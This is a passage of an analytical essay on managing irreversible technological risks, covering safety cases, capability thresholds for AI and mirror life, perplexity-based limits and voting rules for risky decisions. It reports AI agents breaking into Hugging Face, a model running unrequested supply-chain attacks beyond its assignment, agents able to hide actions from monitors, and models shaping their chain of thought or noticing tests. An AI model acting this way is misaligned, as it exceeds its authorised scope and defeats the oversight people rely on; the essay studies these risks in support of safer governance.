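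Grace's survey also shows how unreliable these estimates are. Another group of respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance of the same catastrophe happening because humans could not control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice that of the first group, even though the catastrophe cannot be more likely to happen in this one way than to happen at all.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such estimates. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against the launch. They, too, had no large statistical trials to support their warning. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise, disputed probabilities, and have to when doing nothing is one of the options. The paper also argues that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, in reply to the objection that accepting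 such estimates would let anyone stop anything by inventing a big enough disaster.

That defence justifies taking the danger seriously, but not drawing fine distinctions between levels of risk. In Jones's model of growth and extinction, a society should use AI for forty years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and never if it is 2 per cent. A survey estimate that doubles with the wording of the question is too imprecise to distinguish between those risks.

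The formula for flawed arguments also applies to pessimistic arguments. Suppose an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe but has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10 per cent if it is flawed. The overall risk is then about 72 per cent. The AI debate includes both very low and very high estimates, and allowing for flawed arguments makes both less extreme.

### Safety cases

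A developer that cannot calculate the risk can still explain why it believes an activity is safe, in enough detail for others to find any mistakes. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and proposes them for both industry self-regulation and government regulation of AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy, but training can also be dangerous if a model can act on the outside world while it learns.

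In a safety case for training, the developer might claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the laboratory, and argue that the model cannot leave its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and that if it did, monitors would detect the escape and staff would stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to break out.

This is layered like the black-hole argument and has the same weakness if the layers can fail together. For example, a model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be able to evade the monitor.

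OpenAI adopted the idea after two incidents in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for successful actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

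The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. They cover training but not deployment, and include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, measuring whether models can detect when they are being tested, keeping records that agents can't alter, and pausing a run automatically when monitors flag serious misbehaviour.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October. Three days before resuming, it had described safety cases as something it was still working towards. Later in October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported findings from a pilot review earlier in the year, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI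 said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

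In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he doubts they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also distrusts listing dangers one by one. His worry resembles Ord's about hidden flaws, because a list can include only the failures that somebody has thought of. He would also count it as an incident when a model attempts something harmful and fails. This seems sensible, since failed attempts are the closest thing the field has to a record of minor accidents.

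### Reviewers with something to lose

The people who understand a dangerous experiment best have usually spent years trying to make it happen. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the colliders to debate whether the machines were safe. He was particularly unimpressed by Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel and called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population.

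A reviewer with a stake in a project can still be right. Bethe was helping to build the atomic bomb when he showed that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and Teller, who had raised the possibility, helped write the report that dismissed it. Ord and colleagues note that a protester's wish to find danger can distort a model as easily as an advocate's wish to find safety. They suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the teams take turns criticising each other's work.

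The Brookhaven reviewers made their worst mistakes in deciding what counted as a comfortable risk, a question on which physicists have no special authority. People outside the field could have set the limit without knowing anything about strangelets. It is harder to separate setting a limit from estimating the risk in AI, because there is no calculated risk to compare with a limit. The same reviewers therefore tend to judge both how dangerous a training run is and whether the danger is acceptable.

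Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and any of them can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This is better than relying on one person's approval, and Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Still, everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. A judge would have even less basis for a decision there than in the collider cases.

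The guidelines also hold the managers in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. These managers have a reason to write an honest case if OpenAI rewards them for finding problems, but a merely persuasive one if it mainly rewards them for finishing the run on time.

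## Recognising a threshold before it is reached

Physicists could calculate whether the Trinity test would ignite the air because Teller had already thought of the danger. With many technologies, nobody knows what to calculate while the technology is still easy to stop. By the time the danger is clear, companies and customers may depend on the technology and resist attempts to control it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980.

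*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with several decades of later experience. Regulation usually came late but often caught up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before people made cars cleaner. The article acknowledges that this approach works only if nothing in nature collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

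Societies have controlled some dangers better than the dilemma suggests. Chemists can often predict what a new factory will emit, even if its products are unfamiliar, because innovation doesn't change the laws of chemistry. Nuclear power stations can fail in more ways than anyone can calculate, but they have few operators, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Societies have also tended to control dangers well when the research itself is the source.

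Recognising a threshold in advance has been harder when scientists have only just discovered how a harm occurs, when the harm depends on how people react to a technology, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of abilities. Advanced AI has all of these difficulties. The threshold for mirror life is easier to recognise in one important respect, because the danger would begin in a laboratory trying to make one particular thing.

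Uncertainty also tends to help whoever wants to go ahead. The ecologists Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters argued this about fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch. Political pressure pushes governments towards optimistic estimates, so overfishing continues despite laws against it. Developers who would profit from crossing a capability threshold have a similar reason to argue that it is still far away.

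### What a usable threshold needs

To escape Collingridge's dilemma, a society needs a warning sign that appears while it can still stop. A useful sign has to meet four requirements:

1. People outside the project can observe it. A rule against building "dangerous" systems is little use if only the builders can tell whether a system is dangerous.
2. It comes before the harm. The first infection with an escaped organism is easy to observe, but by then the organism has escaped.
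3. It leaves time to respond. If inspectors need two months to confirm the sign, governments need six to agree on a response, and developers need one to stop, the sign must appear at least nine months before the harm.
4. Developers can't easily evade it, either by hiding their work or by gaining the same ability in another way.

A sign that a threshold is near needs to be both early and convincing, and these requirements conflict. An early sign leaves more time to act, but it is weaker evidence of danger, and acting on it may stop a lot of harmless work. Waiting for a more convincing sign may leave no time to act.

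Distance on a scale can also be misleading. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains up to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons typically need about 90 per cent. A country that has enriched uranium to 5 per cent has already done most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, even though 5 looks far from 90. Inspectors who understand this can choose a warning level that allows for it. With a newer technology, they may not know how the scale relates to the danger.

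### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Biochemists can already make some of the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of the opposite forms.

A mirror bacterium might be dangerous because living things recognise each other largely by the shapes of their molecules. Many of the immune system's receptors and enzymes might fail to bind to its molecules, just as a right hand doesn't fit a left-handed glove. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it, and the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. If it found enough food, it could spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants that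 had few defences against it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists concluded in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Adamala et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They asked funders not to support research aimed at creating them. They did not think built-in safety features would be enough, partly because someone else could later make a version without them. Some of the scientists, including Kate Adamala, had previously been interested in making mirror cells themselves.

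The 2024 paper "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that creating a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. That is an unusually long warning, and it came before anyone had built an industry on the technology.

The proposed ban covers the finished organism, but people might want to stop earlier, because making the first living mirror cell already crosses the threshold. The most widely discussed stopping point is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins. It would be useful for research and medicine, since the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and drugs made from them could last longer, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Some scientists have asked whether funders should also supervise related work on building ordinary cells from non-living parts.

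Critics object that the danger is too remote to justify restrictions. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared the proposal to banning the transistor over fears of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules in China, argued in Nature in 2025 that research on those molecules should continue, and that people should distinguish it from making mirror life. Adamala and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction and did not ask for a ban on mirror molecules. They and Zhu therefore disagree mainly about how close research should come to making mirror bacteria.

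The harm is also scientifically uncertain. A mirror bacterium might starve, because many of the nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness, although some nutrients have no handedness. Parts of the immune system might still recognise it. No mirror organism exists to study, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments with separate mirror molecules. Making one could settle the question, but that is what the scientists want to prevent.

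Ellington's comparison seems weak because people could respond to cybercrime after it appeared, but they might have no way to recall a bacterium spreading through the soil. The comparison is a better argument against an early stopping point than against the ban itself. A ban on the finished organism would sacrifice little, because most of the expected benefits come from the molecules.

Mirror life meets the first requirement unusually well. Scientists can say in advance exactly what a mirror cell would be, and a laboratory either has one or doesn't. The stopping point must also come early enough, which is the subject of the dispute over the ribosome. Evasion is harder to rule out, because a secret programme could use equipment and materials with ordinary purposes.

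By January 2026 the warning had not led to an international plan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed mirror life among the major biological threats in its annual Doomsday Clock statement that month, and noted that the international community had not agreed on how to address it. By the scientists' estimate, governments still had most of a decade, but they could have less time if research speeds up.

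### OpenAI's "Critical" level

The leading AI companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model at the lower "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

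On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

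OpenAI made these decisions itself, without needing approval from anyone outside the company. Under the 2025 framework, a group of staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release began, the British government's AI Security Institute reported results from testing a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2 per cent of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model did this in 6.3 per cent of runs.

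The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its controls before it was certain that Astra had crossed it. Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out is sensible, because proof may come too late. But the threshold determined how OpenAI released Astra and did not stop the release. OpenAI also had to build the model before it could tell which level it had reached, so the test could prevent wide access to a Critical model but not its creation. How much protection this gives depends on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing the model.

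### When AI builds its successors

Several AI researchers consider recursive self-improvement the most important threshold. In this process, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. People already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model. The process becomes recursive when the improved model is also better at building the one after it.

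Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by 30 per cent. The second takes 8.4 months, the third 5.9 and the fourth 4.1. If nothing slowed this down, even an endless series of generations would take only 40 months in total (12 ÷ 0.3). In practice, the time needed for experiments and the limited supply of computer chips would slow it down.

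Human involvement is one thing that could slow progress. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, progress can be at most ten times as fast as before. If AI does 99 per cent, the limit rises to a hundred times. The remaining human work therefore slows progress far more than its share suggests, and companies in a race have a strong reason to remove it, even though it may be the part in which people check what the AI has done.

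No obvious event marks the point at which AI begins to take over AI research. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that AI has already had meaningful input into the design of OpenAI's latest models. The company attributes most of its recent progress to long-term research and investment in computing, and only part of it to automation. If a society waits for an announcement that AI has taken over the research, people may already be doing little of it by then.

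OpenAI and Anthropic both want to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it must not happen while people remain so uncertain about how to make AI behave as intended. He was replying to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI.

### Pachocki's proposal

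In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed a single measure for comparing AI models and setting limits on them. Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token, and average the results. The average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower value is better. For example, if a model gives one token a probability of a half and another a probability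 of a quarter, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is 1.04.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, from 2022, and described what the models could do at each level. The third column below converts each figure into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that appeared |
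|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The differences look small, but Pachocki believes they matter a great deal. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, he says, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single chat thread. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

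Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a series of common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. For example, he says they might first have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers now rely heavily on this method, but he expects it and similar methods to become less reliable as models improve.

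This is urgent because AI could help produce a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not quickly enough to keep up.

Sam Altman endorsed the proposal, but it still lacks most of what an agreement would need. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Pachocki also did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

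### How much time would a limit leave?

One clear advantage of perplexity as a warning sign is that developers can measure it during training, before they can test what the finished model can do. Kaplan says they can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining.

There may still be little warning before a threshold is reached. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

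The evidence for the change of speed comes from figures OpenAI published for only 13 models, all measured on text from its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits using only a small amount of text. Even at half the reported rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about nine months. Rival companies and their governments could easily take longer to negotiate an agreement.

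### What perplexity misses

Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's list of four weaknesses in his own measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible score.

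No model can predict text perfectly, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown, which makes it hard to say how large an improvement is. If the minimum on OpenAI's text were 0.60, going from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, about as large a share as the whole step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If it were 0.40, the same improvement would remove only a fifteenth. As with enriching uranium, equal distances on the scale may not mean equal progress towards the danger.

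Comparing companies is partly a technical problem. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.69 per token and appears to have reached the window where Pachocki expects new abilities.

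OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't proposing a specific rule and that the adjustment would be easy. They seem right about the arithmetic, since one could divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Manheim's complaint is more about fairness. He argues that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the first version puts them at a disadvantage.

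Better prediction also doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models if that model is more confident. For example, on a series of questions with two possible answers, one model might give the right answer a probability of 51 per cent every time. It always chooses correctly, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. A second model might give the right answer 99 per cent on nine questions out of ten and 10 per cent on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, but its log-perplexity is lower, and therefore better, at 0.24. Such extreme cases may be rare among large language models, so the result is more a reason not to rely on small differences in perplexity than a reason to discard the measure.

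### Kaplan's reply

Perplexity's most important weakness as a basis for a limit is that it does not reflect later training. To support this, Kaplan compares the log-perplexity of both companies' models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
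|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost identical on Pachocki's measure but far apart on the other. OpenAI had improved the later two mainly by reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show a similar but smaller gap. Their losses are nearly equal, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.

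A limit on pretraining could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about this because a model trained with a badly designed reward can learn to maximise it in ways its developers never wanted. In Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour, its models with more pretraining have had somewhat better (lower) scores, from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest. But he cautions that models have become better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

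Developers could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thinks a company could make its model's perplexity look worse while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Manheim agrees that this would be easy, but thinks most other measures are easier to manipulate. An inspector with access to the training run might notice the manipulation, but probably not one who saw only the published score.

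Limits on computing power can also miss capable models as training becomes more efficient, even if the limits looked high when legislators chose them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and far fewer for many of them.

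Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also have developers wait a while before using a new model internally to build its successor. Pachocki had already called for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so they disagree mainly about which measure should count most. Kaplan has the better evidence on that point. His company might also prefer rules that do not single out pretraining, but his motives don't affect the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3.

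Perplexity still seems worth including because a sharp fall in it at least shows that something has changed, while a test of mathematical or cyber ability can detect only an ability that somebody thought to test. Such a fall would be a useful reason to investigate further, though perplexity would make a poor limit by itself.

### OpenAI's essay of 30 November

A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI published an essay that made it part of a broader policy. The company wants to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

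OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and considers it, together with other tests, the most promising basis for those thresholds. It thinks the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. The essay gives no number for any threshold and leaves society to decide how far AI should surpass people.

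The analogy with IQ is strained. An IQ score compares a person with other people, whereas perplexity compares a model's predictions with a piece of text. Limiting how intelligent AI may become relative to people would require another measure to connect perplexity with human intelligence, and OpenAI doesn't supply one. OpenAI itself says that perplexity also doesn't capture the step-by-step reasoning that made its models so much more capable.

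Leaving out the number is defensible for an opening proposal, since rivals are more likely to join an agreement they helped to write. But it also means that OpenAI has not yet committed to any stopping point. At the 2026 rate of progress, log-perplexity falls by about 0.013 a month, so six months of negotiation would be enough time for models to go from 0.76 to about 0.68. Companies have weakened their safety pledges before, so even a precise number would need something to stop them from weakening it later.

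### Finding out too late

Pachocki's figures show which abilities appeared at which levels, but he compiled the list afterwards and says it was not obvious beforehand that the abilities would appear where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said nobody on Earth had predicted it. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 extends the same pattern, so it is a guess about when something will happen that does not specify what.

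Some abilities also stay hidden after a model has reached the level that makes them possible. GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively. OpenAI later trained models such as o1 to reason much better, with little change in perplexity. The pretraining that made these reasoning models possible had finished long before anyone could test them for any new risks. A developer that stopped exactly at an agreed limit might therefore already have a model with dangerous abilities that further training would bring out.

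A threshold for AI should therefore come well before the level at which people expect trouble. If developers expected new abilities at 0.70 and agreed to stop at 0.72, the margin would equal less than seven weeks of progress at the 2026 rate.

Gradual change creates another difficulty. Suppose each new version of a model is 3 per cent more capable than the last, and regulators investigate only when a version improves on its predecessor by 10 per cent. They will never investigate, even though the model will be twice as capable after 24 versions. Comparing each version with a fixed starting point would solve that problem, but it would not identify the first version that people could no longer control. There might be no such version if control weakened a little each time.

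The milestone for going further may be as hard to recognise as the threshold. Stein-Perlman says nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and doubts that anyone will find out soon. OpenAI reasonably chose monitorability as the first condition, since people who cannot follow what a model is doing will struggle to establish anything else about it. But the models best at hiding their reasoning may also look the most monitorable. Kaplan reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked. A monitoring method would therefore have to work against a model trying to defeat it.

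Deciding where to stop is much easier when people can describe the dangerous thing before anyone makes it, as they can with mirror life. Biologists understand the path to mirror life fairly well, though they disagree about how far along it to stop. AI developers can't yet describe their path that way, so any numerical threshold they agree on will be partly arbitrary. It could still make them stop at regular intervals to look for unexpected abilities, which they don't have to do now.

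Kaplan's suggested delay before a new model helps to build its successor has a similar advantage. Nobody has to predict the model's abilities, because researchers would have time to discover them before the next generation arrived. But the delay protects people only if the model can do little harm while researchers study it. That condition may not hold, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

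## Voting rules for decisions that cannot be undone

Even when people can see a threshold coming, any one person able to cross it can do so alone unless there is a rule for deciding together. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for "a touch of home" and some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

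*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of a general problem. When many people can each take an action that affects everyone, they will take it too often, even if they all want what is best for everyone. The person who acts is the one with the highest estimate of the action's value, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. A similar problem arises in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

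### One yes is enough

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, so nobody should do it. Each person who could do it estimates its value, with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She goes ahead if her estimate is above zero, which happens when her error is greater than +1. This has a probability p of about 16 per cent. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

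| People able to act | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards acting. If the act had a true value of +1 instead, at least one of five people would almost certainly do it, which is the right result. Not having a rule therefore causes harm only when the act is a bad idea.

Real cases are harder to judge. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

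### Messages to the stars

In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message to a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Other groups, including the Lone Signal project in 2013, have since sent messages to closer stars. Baum considers the choice to send such messages a great downside dilemma that humanity has never resolved, because extraterrestrials might share their knowledge and help solve our problems, or they might enslave or kill us. No reply had arrived when he wrote in 2014, and one from Arecibo's target would arrive about 50,000 years after the message was sent.

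A single group with a powerful enough transmitter can send a message to extraterrestrials on behalf of the whole planet, and astronomers who oppose sending it cannot call it back. Later senders also learn almost nothing from earlier messages about whether sending one is safe, because decades of silence afterward are very weak evidence. After the Trinity test, by contrast, physicists knew that an atomic explosion had not ignited the air.

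Lone Signal paid Baum to contribute to a risk analysis of its messages into space. The analysis found no significant risk because the transmitter was no stronger than the radio and television signals that already leak into space. This reasoning would not apply to a much stronger transmitter. Some people want nobody to send high-power messages until humanity understands the risks better, though Baum notes that this is controversial.

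A vote among everyone with a transmitter on whether to signal extraterrestrials would stop the most optimistic group from deciding for the rest. But voting would produce no evidence about extraterrestrials, and because all the voters lack such evidence, they would still be guessing.

### Giving way to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, people who want to act for the common good, and who know that others could act too, should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias toward action that arises when any one of them can act without the others' agreement.

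The people making the decision could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the matter, but people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing can also be dangerous, for instance when scientists are arguing about whether to publish the recipe for a virus.

A person who cannot consult the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Her decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, so she should ask how good the idea is likely to be if her estimate is the highest. In one example, where the true values of possible acts vary as much as people's errors, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. If the four use that cut-off instead of acting on any positive estimate, the chance that at least one of them carries out an act worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while an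 act worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

This calculation is difficult for most people, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people defer to the group in their actions while keeping their own opinions. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since tall people are no more optimistic than short ones. A majority vote is better because it uses everybody's judgement. With five people and an act worth −1, it reduces the chance of a mistake from 58 to 3 per cent. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to imagine its result.

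One objection is that conformity would also have silenced people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, but most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history, and the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession.

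Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Scholars were once so deferential to authority that some unilateral action may have been a useful correction, whereas scientists now win prizes for being original and being first.

History is also a poor guide to this danger, because if a maverick had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to record it. Most celebrated dissenters said or published something, rather than releasing an organism or setting off an explosion. A society could therefore forbid people to cross a dangerous threshold alone without forbidding them to criticise the group. That is much harder when publishing would itself cross the threshold, because a group that can suppress dangerous information can also suppress evidence of its own mistakes.

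### How many votes should it take?

A simple majority makes sense if wrongly going ahead is about as bad as wrongly refusing. With an irreversible technology, wrongly going ahead may be thousands of times worse.

Suppose n judges each say whether a technology is safe, and each is right with probability q, independently of the others. Every vote for "safe" multiplies the odds that the technology is safe by q/(1 − q), and every vote for "dangerous" divides them by the same amount. If k judges vote "safe", the odds become

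prior odds × (q/(1 − q))^(2k − n)

Going ahead has a positive expected value when the odds that the technology is safe are greater than L/G, where L is the loss if it is dangerous and G is the gain if it is safe.

If each of the 21 judges is right 70 per cent of the time, each vote changes the odds that the technology is safe by a factor of 7/3. The table assumes that the technology is as likely to be safe as dangerous before anyone votes.

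| Loss compared with gain | Votes needed | Chance of approving a safe technology | Chance of approving a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 | 97% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 times larger | 15 | 55% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 1,000,000 times larger | 19 | 2.7% | 1 in 80 million |

The last rule would reject 97 per cent of safe technologies, which is a reason to find better judges. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, a panel of 21 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time needs 20 votes to go ahead, but only 13 if they are each right 90 per cent of the time.

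Adding judges also lowers the share of the vote needed. With 101 judges who are right 70 per cent of the time, 55 votes, barely more than half, are enough for the thousandfold loss. The result depends on the lead, not the share of the vote, and the lead is nine votes both here and in the group of 21. The size of the danger therefore can't by itself justify a fixed fraction such as two-thirds.

### When the judges share a mistake

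These results assume that the judges make mistakes independently. Condorcet made the same assumption in his jury theorem of 1785, where he showed that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group will almost always be right.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a dangerous technology would look exactly like a safe one to every judge, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty test. A dangerous technology is then at least 1 per cent as likely as a safe one to produce any given vote. If the odds of safety start out even, no vote can raise them above 100 to 1, whether 15 of 21 judges are in favour or all of them are, and adding ten thousand more judges would not change this. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, no vote would justify going ahead unless the chance of such a shared mistake were below about one in 1,000.

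Voters who rely on the same model can all make the same mistake. The designers of the Castle Bravo test all missed a lithium reaction, and a vote among them would probably have been unanimous. A second team with a different kind of evidence would have been more useful than another hundred designers using the same model.

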